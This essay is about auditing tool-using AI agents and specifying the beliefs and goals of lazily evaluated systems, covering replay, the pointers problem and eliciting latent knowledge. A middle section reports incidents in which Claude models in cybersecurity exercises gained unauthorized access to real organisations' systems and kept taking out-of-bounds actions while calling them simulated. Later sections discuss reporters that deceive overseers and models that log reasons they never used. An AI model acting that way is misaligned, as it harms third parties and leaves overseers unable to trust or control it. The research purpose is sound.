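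Gemini 3 made 0.86 calls per simple problem and 0.88 per hard one, so difficulty barely affected how often it called tools. With tools, its accuracy rose from 12% to 63% on hard problems but fell from 98% to 86% on simple ones. GPT-5.2 called tools much less often, and its accuracy on simple problems fell from 99% to 95%. Part of these changes may be a selection effect, because it appears that the same eight attempts were used both to sort the problems and to measure baseline accuracy. A model that solved a problem by luck will tend to do worse on it next time, with or without tools. An auditor can avoid this effect by using one set of attempts to sort the problems and another to measure the baseline.

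Zeng and colleagues estimated how often a model could solve each problem without tools, using 1,024 attempts per problem. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 tool calls on problems it solved more than 90% of the time without tools, but it often made no calls on problems it solved less than 20% of the time. Not calling a tool is therefore weak evidence that the model knew the answer.

Training explains part of this. When developers reward only correct final answers, an unnecessary call does not lower the model's reward, and the researchers found that calls increased during such training. Adding a reward for efficiency cut calls by 61% to 67% in two models without reducing accuracy.

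### Tools with poor documentation

A model's beliefs about a tool matter as much as the tool's reply. In an example from Hallinan and colleagues, someone asks two tools how long a person with flu is contagious. One draws on online forums, and its answer is five to seven days after symptoms appear. The other draws on medical journals, and its answer adds that the contagious period starts about a day before symptoms. If each tool's description is just "answers questions", the model has no basis for choosing the better source.

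Some tools behave predictably but come with missing or inaccurate instructions. Others, such as search engines, are too complex for even their makers to describe fully. To test the effect of missing instructions, the researchers hid the names of functions and removed the information about arguments, but kept the descriptions of what each function did. GPT-5 completed none of the tasks, because it kept calling the functions without arguments. After a model rewrote the descriptions using the results of earlier calls, GPT-5's success rate rose to 86%. With the full original instructions, it was 95%.

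In another test, GPT-5 played chess by choosing which of four programs should make each move. Each program specialized in a different stage of the game. GPT-5 chose the right program 64% of the time with accurate descriptions of the programs and 24% of the time without them, about the same as choosing at random.

An auditor should ask the model what each tool does. If the exchange-rate tool returns the rate banks use to trade with each other, a traveller at an exchange counter will probably get less than the 110 dollars the assistant calculated for 100 euros. The assistant's arithmetic would be correct, but it would have used a different rate from the one the counter offers.

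### One hundred euros, converted twice

We can ignore evaluation order in a lazy probabilistic program when repeated requests return the same value, skipping unused computations doesn't affect the result, and neither does reordering computations. Tool calls can violate all three conditions.

Suppose the assistant looks up the euro-dollar exchange rate at 9:00, gets 1.10, and reports that 100 euros is worth 110 dollars. At 15:00 the user asks again, a second lookup returns 1.12, and the assistant reports 112. The harness could make the answers consistent by caching the first lookup's result, so that the assistant says 110 both times, but the 15:00 answer would then be 2 dollars too low.

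The two replies conflict only if the assistant stores both as "the exchange rate". If it stores 1.10 as the rate at 9:00 and 1.12 as the rate at 15:00, both remain true, and it can safely reuse each one for questions about its own time. A question about the current rate still requires a rule for how old a reply may be. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tested 18 models on conversations with gaps between messages and found that they often ignored the time that had passed, relying on old replies too much or too little. *ChronoState* (2026) tries to help by giving a model the elapsed time through a separate channel outside the visible prompt.

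Calls can also alter the world. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) represents this by giving the tools a state. Each call takes the current state and returns an output and a new state. A rate lookup may leave the state unchanged, but a call that exchanges the 100 euros changes it. An auditor therefore can't delete the exchange call just because its output wasn't used, or repeat it to check the answer.

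Order matters for the same reason. The euro account holds 100 if the assistant checks it before exchanging the money and 0 if it checks afterwards. Even lookups that change nothing can depend on order if the facts they look up change over time. For example, 100 euros is too little to pay a bill of 111 dollars at the 9:00 exchange rate but enough at the 15:00 rate.

### The audit, step by step

The audit begins by defining the system's boundary, which should specify the model version, the prompt, the tools and their descriptions, the harness, and any saved memory. If saved memory is inside the boundary, a rate that the assistant checked and saved might count as its belief, as the entry in Otto's notebook did. Fixing the boundary makes later results comparable, but the system can still change if the company that runs an outside tool changes that tool without notice.

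The auditor then records every call, its arguments, the tool's raw reply, the text the model received, and the time. Timestamps let the auditor tell a changed rate from a contradiction, but developers often leave them out. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a test in which researchers ran existing agent logs through an automatic monitor. None of the logs had timestamps, and few recorded whether anyone had approved an action. A complete record shows what information reached the model, but not whether the tool's reply was true or whether the model used it.

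If an auditor replays a run with its recorded tool replies, changes in the world can't explain a different answer. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) saves the input and output of each model call, tool call and routing decision. A full replay returns the saved output for all of these, so it tests the surrounding code but not the model. Cut-point replay runs chosen parts live, so an auditor can run the model again while the tools return their saved replies. If the assistant says "110 dollars" in 97 of 100 such runs, the recorded input almost determines the answer.

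Replay software has to match each reply to the right call. Chawla and Koul number the calls to each tool, so the first lookup of the euro rate gets the morning's reply, 1.10, and the second gets the afternoon's, 1.12. The system in *The Log is the Agent* (2026) files replies under the tool's name and arguments, so two identical requests for the euro rate have the same key, which isn't enough on its own to distinguish the morning's reply from the afternoon's.

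Replay can fail if a live model requests something that isn't in the record, or if a tool depends on a clock or database that nobody recorded. Chawla and Koul's software reproduced six recorded failures perfectly in 20 repetitions, but those recordings used simulated models. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, explains that the outputs of real hosted models vary even at temperature 0, because of rounding and because the calculation depends on how many requests the server processes together. He therefore reports how often a replay matches the original actions.

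Next, the auditor alters one tool's reply or removes the tool. Changing the recorded rate from 1.10 to 1.15 should change the answer from 110 to 115 dollars. If the answer is still 110, the number came from another source, perhaps an earlier message. If the auditor removes the tool and the answer is 108, that number comes from the assistant's weights. Removing a tool also removes its description from the prompt, so the auditor should also try keeping the description and having the tool return an error.

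A single altered run proves little because each later step of the model is partly random, so Shah compares many continuations and reports confidence intervals. Testing one step at a time can also mislead when steps interact. If a web search supplies the same rate, removing the exchange-rate tool may change nothing, even though the answer depends on having one of the two. Shah's software can divide responsibility among the steps by averaging each step's effect over different combinations of the others. In an artificial case where failure required two separate errors, it assigned them 0.44 and 0.45, and almost nothing to an irrelevant third step. These tests show what the answer depends on in this conversation, but not how the model would treat a very different reply from the tool, since it might reject a rate of 5.00 as a fault. To test tools that change the world, the auditor needs a safe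 copy of the systems they act on.

Changing the order of questions tests whether earlier answers influence later ones. With the rate held at 1.10, the auditor can ask in one copy of the conversation what 100 euros is worth and then whether it will cover a bill of 111 dollars. In another copy, the auditor asks about the bill first. The answers should be "110 dollars" and "no" in both. If they repeatedly differ between the copies, the order affected how the model read the facts. Matching answers may still share an error, such as ignoring a bank fee.

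Finally, the auditor lists lookups that the assistant could have made but did not. For example, it may have had a tool that reports bank fees and never called it. With a 3% fee, the 100 euros would buy 106.70 dollars. The record should distinguish an unused tool from one that failed. *CascadeLedger* (2026) does this for systems that route questions between services by recording abstentions, unavailable services and calls skipped to save money as separate events. If a missed lookup has no side effects, the auditor can run it to see what the assistant might have learned. This doesn't show what the assistant would have concluded, since it might have misread or rejected the reply. The list can't include every possible search engine query, because a search engine accepts any text.

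### What Claude models took their surroundings to be

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports an audit of this kind that followed real harm. In four incidents, Claude models taking part in cybersecurity exercises gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. The audit concentrated on three of the incidents and examined whether the models had mistaken the real systems for part of the exercise.

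Anthropic published its first account of the attacks, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), on 30 July. According to the September assessment, that account attributed the attacks to the models' belief that the targets were simulated, because the models had often written this in their reasoning. In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' own statements. It has also signed an agreement for an independent investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems.

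The most worrying case involved Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each tool reply from the incident in isolation and asked whether the reply came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the replies likely to be real. During the incident, the model had clearly treated new evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. It had described the evidence as simulated in 72% and ignored the question in 27%.

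Anthropic concludes that the model could recognize the evidence but that its context biased its interpretation. The comparison isn't quite even, because the researchers asked the copies directly, whereas the original model had only volunteered remarks. The original had also read instructions saying it had no internet access, which gave it some reason to expect a simulation. The 79% therefore shows what the model could infer from the replies alone, but doesn't prove that the model secretly held that view during the incident.

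The researchers also stopped the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it settled on a harmful plan, it acknowledged this in up to 88% of answers, but the figure later fell to almost zero. It rose again to about 40% after the harness shortened the conversation a second time, which is a good reason to include the harness in the boundary. The model normally acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers, but in 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note. The questions partly construct the answers, so no single answer shows what the model believed before it was asked.

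The researchers edited the transcript to test whether the model's stated view controlled its actions. At one decision point, stronger evidence that the target was real raised the share of runs in which the model said it might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model continued with out-of-bounds actions in about 45% of runs either way. By Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use, there is little reason to count this stated doubt as a belief that guided the decision. But when the researchers added an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet, the model abandoned its original route every time, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated alternative.

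The order of information also mattered. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model in 90% of reruns when it came last, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. These replays were limited because they kept the earlier harmful actions in the transcript, and because another Claude model invented the tool replies in longer continuations.

Natural language autoencoders gave weaker evidence. In 44 of 234 actions where the model called its surroundings simulated, the autoencoders' descriptions of the model's activations suggested that something was real. Anthropic treats this as inconclusive because the descriptions can include made-up content.

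An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, wrongly decided that it was a replica, and later stopped when it recognized a real company's name. When researchers reran the transcript from that point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. When they replaced the company's name with an invented one, it never stopped. The name therefore seems to have influenced the decision to stop, but the original run made that response look more reliable than it was.

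Whether Claude Opus 4.7 acted against its target depended more on whether it believed it had permission than on whether it believed the target was real. When asked during the incident, it said 89% of the time that the target was a real company and 75% of the time that it was authorized to access the system. It acted against the target 67% of the time when given a record showing that the business was several years old, compared with 69% without the record. A notice forbidding access reduced the rate to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. When the researchers asked who had granted permission, the model admitted every time that its actions were not permitted.

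## Specifying beliefs and goals about things the system never computes

Suppose an AI system manages the water supply of a region with a million private wells. It estimates a well's condition only when a query depends on it, so it never estimates most of them. An auditor can still ask about any well he likes. Specifying the system's goal is harder, because the official who does it wants safe water for everyone, including households that neither she nor the system will ever consider.

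### Goals that depend on latent variables

In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) explains why a goal like hers is hard to state. He models a person as choosing the action with the highest expected utility, where utility measures how good things are by her own standards. Her world model is a lazily evaluated causal diagram whose variables are mostly latent, including those for trees, cars and other people. Even perfect reasoning wouldn't recover all the details, since a video of a tree doesn't reveal the position of every atom in it.

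Her utility depends on the true values of these variables, not her estimates of them. She wants her husband to be happy, and if he only pretends to be, she hasn't got what she wanted. She can also lose something she cares about without ever finding out. For example, she might pay to have her name engraved on a plate on a spacecraft that will leave the solar system, and an engineer might remove the plate just before launch.

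Because her model is lazy, her utility also depends on variables she will never compute, such as the happiness of a stranger she has never thought about. Some variables may correspond to nothing in the real world, as in Wentworth's example of a person who cares whether ghosts are happy.

The pointers problem is to find which functions of which variables, in the world or in another agent's model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and to define "correspond". Wentworth thinks many latent variables do have a match. For example, trees are a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and even an alien could notice that examining one tree helps it predict others. Even so, an AI trying to help someone inherits her mistakes if it plans with her model, and if it plans with its own, the things she cares about may not appear in it.

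Several obvious ways of teaching an AI what people want fail for this reason. The AI could show someone pictures of possible worlds and ask her to rank them. She will give a low rank to worlds where mass graves appear on the news, but she won't notice a massacre that the pictures leave out, so the AI may wrongly infer that she prefers massacres to go unreported. It could ask her to rank its actions instead, but then she has to predict their consequences, and some actions won't fit into her model of the world at all, just as genetic engineering wouldn't have fit into a medieval scholar's. The AI could also watch her behaviour, but it can't learn from her choices how much she values people whom those choices never affect.

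### Replies and variations

Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, separates the mismatch between the two models from several related difficulties. People can't fully evaluate their own values, so someone has to define what a better evaluation would be. Designers can give an AI only a little information from which to learn the rest of what people value, and human behaviour fits many sets of values. An AI that is still unsure what people value may have an incentive to make people's values easier to satisfy.

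Demski illustrates the mismatch with depression. Many people think of it as a single hidden condition that causes symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. Suppose people want to eliminate depression but can't grasp the more detailed account, while an AI has that account and no variable for depression. The AI shouldn't aim to convince people that depression is gone, and it would do worse if it used their cruder model instead of its own.

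Wentworth looks for the best translation between the two models. Demski objects that there may be no good translation, and that the AI should then recognize the failure instead of using the least bad one. He prefers to start from the beliefs of the people who want help. They can come to trust a brilliant psychiatrist's judgement of how depressed someone is more than their own, even if they can't follow her theory. Similarly, they can believe that an AI's estimates track what they care about better than their own do. The AI's estimates have to track the truth as people conceive of it, because if they only had to match people's own estimates, the AI could succeed by fooling people.

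Demski also gives a harder version of the ghost example. Nothing seems to be lost if someone values the happiness of ghosts and there are none, but suppose a whole society justifies honesty, hard work and not killing relatives by saying that these please the ghosts of its ancestors. If its members learned that there are no ghosts, they might keep all of the rules, some of them or none. They might not trust their own first reaction, so an AI that predicted it correctly would still have to work out what they would want after careful thought.

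Another reply is to give the AI the person's starting beliefs as well as her values. She has no reason to trust the plans of an AI that believes the moon is made of cheese, even if it has her values exactly right. She can accept an AI's conclusions if it reasons from assumptions she would endorse on reflection, and it can still outdo her because it has more evidence and computing power. The difficulty is finding out which assumptions she would endorse.

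A capable AI will probably know what people mean by "tree" or "safe", but its training also has to make it act on that meaning. Suppose a company rewards an AI whenever an engineer approves its design for a fusion generator. The AI may understand exactly what he wants and still produce a design with side effects that he won't notice until later, because its reward depends only on his approval.

Wentworth and David Lorell later proved a partial answer in *Natural Latents* (2025). They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two sets of observations. Each agent has a latent variable that explains everything the two sets have in common, so the sets are independent given its value. Bob's variable is guaranteed to determine Alice's, whichever such variable he uses, if and only if Alice's can be worked out from each set of observations alone. The condition is necessary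 because Bob could use one of the sets itself as his variable.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close to meeting this condition, since we can read it from any large enough portion of the gas. Similarly, if we flip a coin in two batches of 1,000, the same side will almost always be in the majority in both, unless the coin is nearly fair. The theorem implies that any model that fully explains why the batches agree must contain the information about which side the coin favours, even if it has no variable called "bias". But Wentworth and Lorell point out that variables that meet the condition don't always exist. Where one does, the theorem guarantees that a translation exists but doesn't show a specifier how to find it.

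### Comparing options without adding up the total

An agent can pursue a goal that depends on a million wells without examining a million wells. Suppose utility is a sum with one term for the condition of each well:

utility = f(X₁) + f(X₂) + f(X₃) + …

If a choice affects only X₃, all the other terms are the same under every option and cancel out, so the system needs to compute only f(X₃). If a new pump would make f(X₃) 7 and a new filter would make it 9, the filter is better by 2, whatever the state of the other wells. *How We Picture Bayesian Agents* gives the example of someone choosing between a lamb karahi and a burrito, who doesn't have to consider their father's collection of old milk bottles, although they may care about it. The method works even if the list of variables never ends and the total is infinite.

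It does require the terms to be separate. If well 3 is the only backup for well 7, the value of a filter on well 3 depends on whether well 7 works, so the system has to compute X₇ too.

Most real choices affect many things slightly, and a lazy system needs a rule for when to stop computing these effects. Suppose it ignores any effect smaller than 0.01. Repairing a pump near the control centre adds 5 to a single term. Reducing the fertilizer that seeps into the groundwater adds 0.001 to the term for each of a million remote wells, or 1,000 in total. The system values the fertilizer reduction at zero and repairs the pump.

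A lower threshold helps only if it is low enough for the number of variables. To be sure that a million ignored gains can't outweigh a lead of 5, the system can ignore only effects smaller than 0.000005. If the model has infinitely many variables, no threshold above zero is safe.

*How We Picture Bayesian Agents* predicts that differences between options will quickly fade to nothing as they pass through the model. But the number of affected variables may grow faster than the effects shrink. If each effect halves at every step along the diagram while the number of affected variables triples, the combined effect after ten steps is about 58 times the original. Small effects can also matter when random noise hides them. If we know that less fertilizer makes water slightly safer, the benefit is real even though no single household could detect it. The expected value may well be zero, though, if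 nobody can predict whether an effect will be good or bad.

A better solution is to use the generator. If one rule describes all the remote wells, the system can compute the effect on a typical well and multiply it by the number of wells, which takes one evaluation and a count. The specifier should therefore apply the threshold to the total effect on a group of similar variables, so that the system doesn't discard the effects one at a time.

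### Stored values that disagree

When the benefits of an action arrive many steps later, recalculating them for each decision takes a lot of computation, so many systems store the values of intermediate states. For example, a robot might carry a water filter from A to B to C, where installing it is worth 10. If each step before C multiplies the value by 0.9, the system stores 10 for C, 9 for B and 8.1 for A. It then learns that the well at C is almost dry, so the filter is worth only 5 there. It updates the value for C but leaves the values for A and B unchanged.

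The Bellman equation gives a local check on stored values, because the value of a state should equal the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. At B, the equation gives 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, but the system has stored 9, so the check fails. At A, it gives 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, which matches the stored value, even though the correct value is now 4.05. The error at A shows up only after the system has corrected B, so one change can require a long series of corrections.

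If the Bellman equation holds exactly at every state, the stored values are correct for the system's model and policy. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, show that values can nearly satisfy the equation and still be far off. With a discount of 0.99, values that are all 100 too high miss by only 1, because 100 − 0.99 × 100 = 1. Values that are wrong by 1 in random directions also miss by 1 on average. An auditor who sees only the average size of the mismatch can't tell errors of 100 from errors of 1.

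Another problem is that a lazy system can check only the parts of the model it has computed. Suppose all rewards are 0, so every true value is 0, and the system has computed a single step from one state to the next. If it stores 99 for the first state and 100 for the next, or any other pair in the same ratio, the equation holds exactly. Fujimoto and colleagues found the same problem in standard benchmarks. Training that directly minimized the mismatch between the two sides of the equation produced smaller mismatches than an iterative method did, but larger errors in the values.

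Even a complete check compares the stored values only with the system's own model and rewards, so a system that cares about the happiness of ghosts can pass the check if it stores consistent values for every haunted house.

### Four ways to write a specification

The official in charge of the wells has to decide what to specify: the generator itself, the answers to particular queries, how answers must relate to one another, or the records the system must keep.

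| What the specification fixes | What it guarantees | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| The generator | Every implied belief, including those that nobody will query | Someone must know the right rules, fix the method of evaluation and clear out old stored results |
| The answers to a list of queries | The listed answers | Someone must find out each answer, for example by a laboratory test of each well |
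| Relations between answers | No contradictions of the chosen kind among the answers compared, even where nobody knows the truth | The system must compute extra answers to compare; a million wells make about 500 billion pairs |
| A record of how each answer arose | An auditor can trace the answer to its inputs and repeat the steps | Storage, slower answers, and time to read the records |

A system can meet any of these requirements and still be wrong. Suppose the official writes a rule that predicts the arsenic in a well from its depth and the surrounding rock. The rule settles the system's beliefs about all the wells, and is right wherever the arsenic comes from the rock. If a tannery contaminates forty wells, the system will classify them as safe, because the rule has no variable for tanneries. If the system were a language model, the official could freeze its weights, but she couldn't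 tell from reading them what they imply about the wells.

Suppose instead that a laboratory tests 1,000 of the wells for her and finds that 900 are safe, and she requires the system to get all 1,000 right. A system could store these results in a table and answer "safe" for all the others. If the other 999,000 wells are like the sample, it will be wrong about roughly 99,900 of them. She could detect this by withholding some of the results and testing the system on them later. Correct answers on those wells would be evidence, but not a guarantee, that the system is right about the rest.

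She could also require the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" to add up to 1 for every well. A system that always answers 0.9 for "safe" and 0.1 for "unsafe" would pass, even though it doesn't distinguish clean wells from poisoned ones. It would also pass if she required similar answers for neighbouring wells.

A record of how each answer arose can be accurate even when the answer is false. If a broken sensor always shows 2 micrograms of arsenic per litre, the system can log the reading and do its arithmetic correctly, yet still call a poisoned well safe. A system that writes its own explanations may also log reasons it never used, as language models did when they justified choices they had made at random. Publishing a hash of the log would show that nobody changed it afterwards, but not that its entries were true.

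These requirements work better together. Laboratory results can reveal a system that always answers 0.9, and a log of the system's calculations can reveal one that relies on a table. But the laboratory can only reveal errors about wells it can test, and the official also wants to know about contamination that the system has detected and people can't detect.

### "Report what you believe"

She might require the system to report what it believes. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has studied how to make a system do this. ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

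*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical vault that protects a diamond. A predictor takes camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The owner chooses actions whose predicted footage looks good. But the footage might look good because a thief has tampered with the camera. The predictor must have represented the tampering somehow, or it couldn't have predicted the footage.

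Christiano and colleagues add a reporter, which answers questions using the predictor's internal computation. People train it on cases simple enough for them to know the answers. They worry about two possible results of this training:

- A direct translator finds the variables in the predictor's model that represent the diamond and converts them into human terms.
- A human simulator looks only at the predicted footage and works out what a person watching it would conclude.

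The translator and the simulator both answer every training question correctly. But when a thief's trick is good enough to fool people, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe.

Harder training questions don't necessarily help. If people use AI assistants to understand more sophisticated tricks, a reporter that simulates these better-informed people will also answer the harder questions correctly. Rewarding simplicity doesn't necessarily help either. The simulator needs a model of human reasoning, which stays the same size, whereas the translator may have to grow as the predictor's model grows. With a large enough predictor, the simulator could be simpler than the translator.

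Christiano and colleagues also consider requiring certain relations between answers. Suppose some actions have a 1% chance of stopping a thief and, through a software flaw that people don't understand, an independent 49% chance of tampering with the camera so that the diamond appears safe. The diamond will then appear safe about half the time. People think the chance of tampering is also only 1%, so when the diamond appears safe, they consider a rescue and tampering about equally likely. Over many cases, the simulator will therefore report a rescue about 25% of the time, tampering about 25% of the time, and both together less than 1% of the time, whereas independent events with those rates would coincide about 6% of the time. The translator will report a rescue 1% of the time, tampering 49% of the time, and both together about 0.5% of the time, as expected for independent events. A penalty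 for unexplained negative correlations would therefore favour the translator.

However, a more elaborate simulator could detect correlations that people would find suspicious and adjust its answers to remove them. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way of cheating always exists. They are less sure that it would take less computation than translating honestly, and describe their argument for this as far from conclusive.

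Another idea is to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. ARC's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which the simulator uses that state as a random seed to choose one of the situations that fit the footage. Its answers vary with the state, but it still doesn't translate what the state represents.

Christiano and colleagues were most hopeful about examining why a reporter's answers are consistent. A translator's answers should be consistent because of the predictor's structure, while a simulator's should be consistent because it does its own search for explanations of the footage. ARC's current research has a related aim, which its new executive director describes in *Returning to ARC* as finding mechanistic explanations of how neural networks behave and using them to detect misalignment. ARC has also launched a contest to improve its methods for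 estimating the behaviour of randomly generated networks.

### Honest reports about things nobody has computed

Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor in this example computes a probability distribution over all the variables in its model, so the translator always has something to translate. Suppose instead that the predictor is lazy and works out that a recording will replace the camera's live signal. The footage then no longer depends on the diamond, so the predictor never computes where the diamond is, and the translator has no computed location to translate.

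Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge, but they list signs of it. One sign is that some feature of the computation reliably correlates with the fact, and that this correlation improves the system's predictions. By that standard, the lazy predictor knows about the recording but not about the diamond. It could honestly report that the footage will be a recording and that it hasn't worked out where the diamond is. This would warn the owner if he asked about the footage, but if he asked only about the diamond, the true answer "not computed" would tell him very little.

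Accepting "not computed" as an answer also creates a loophole. If training penalizes reports of bad news, it may favour systems that leave bad news uncomputed. A better specification would require the system to run its generator on the question, within a stated budget, and report that it did so. For one of the wells, the report might read, "No result was stored. One was computed for this question from depth and rock type in ten seconds, giving a 0.93 probability that the well is safe." The reader can then tell that 0.93 is an implied belief and that nothing in the system was using it before. If another run could give a different figure, the report should include the spread.

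Honesty requires something different when a system constructs an answer than when it recalls one. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, Alice asks Bob to pick a random number and he says 7. "It was random" is an acceptable explanation, even if some process in his brain that Alice doesn't understand produced the number. If she asks him for the capital of France and he says "Paris", "He learned it at school" is acceptable only if that is why he said it. Likewise, if a language model names a secret number that it chose only when someone asked, it should say that it did.

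Some knowledge may also arise while the system works on a question. A predictor might train a small special-purpose model in the middle of a prediction, or run a program in a scratch space. A reporter that has learned to translate the predictor's usual variables may be unable to translate the new ones. Christiano and colleagues suggest asking the system for a certificate, which is evidence that its answer is good. For example, the system could show that the answer came from the fastest function that answers a broad range of questions well. They consider this plausible but very uncertain.

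### Whether a readable world model would be enough

Reporters would matter less if people could read the system's world model themselves. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* (2023) argues that perfect access to an advanced AI's world model would be enough to align it, even if its goals and plans stayed opaque. People could find the variable for what they want and retrain the system to pursue it. They could also keep only the world model and either train a new policy on it or write a search procedure for it by hand.

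The essay gives a reason to think this is easier than understanding the whole system. Many parts of an advanced AI would have to use the same world model, so that model would need a consistent format, and anyone who worked out the format could read all of it at once. But the essay also presents evidence that the language models of its time had no unified world model. When researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, its answers about the tower changed, but it didn't mention the tower when asked about Rome. The essay suggests that researchers may have overlooked a unified world model, or that one may appear only in more capable systems. Today's language models are far more capable, so the old result may not apply to them, but greater capability alone doesn't show that they have a unified world model.

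Lazy evaluation raises a separate objection. Someone who knows all the rules of Conway's Game of Life and the starting grid may still have to run the game for a thousand steps to find out whether a particular cell will be alive. They also need to know which patterns of cells matter to them. Christiano and colleagues use this game as an example of mismatched models, where the predictor represents individual cells but people think in terms of moving objects. To answer a question about one of those objects, the translator has to identify the corresponding pattern of cells.

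The system may also lack the variable that people want. A planner that only has to be value equivalent to its environment may represent nothing about the colour of a room, and a system that writes a new program for each question has no lasting list of variables to read. If people care about ghosts, they may learn from a perfectly readable model that it represents nothing like a ghost, but they will still have to decide what they want instead.

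The essay's claim is most convincing for a system that uses one stable model for everything and has a variable for the thing people care about. If the official could find the variable for the arsenic in a well, she could make the system's goal depend on it directly, so that a low reading from a broken sensor would no longer count as success. She would still have to make sure the system takes that variable into account for the million remote wells, where each effect is small enough for the system to ignore.
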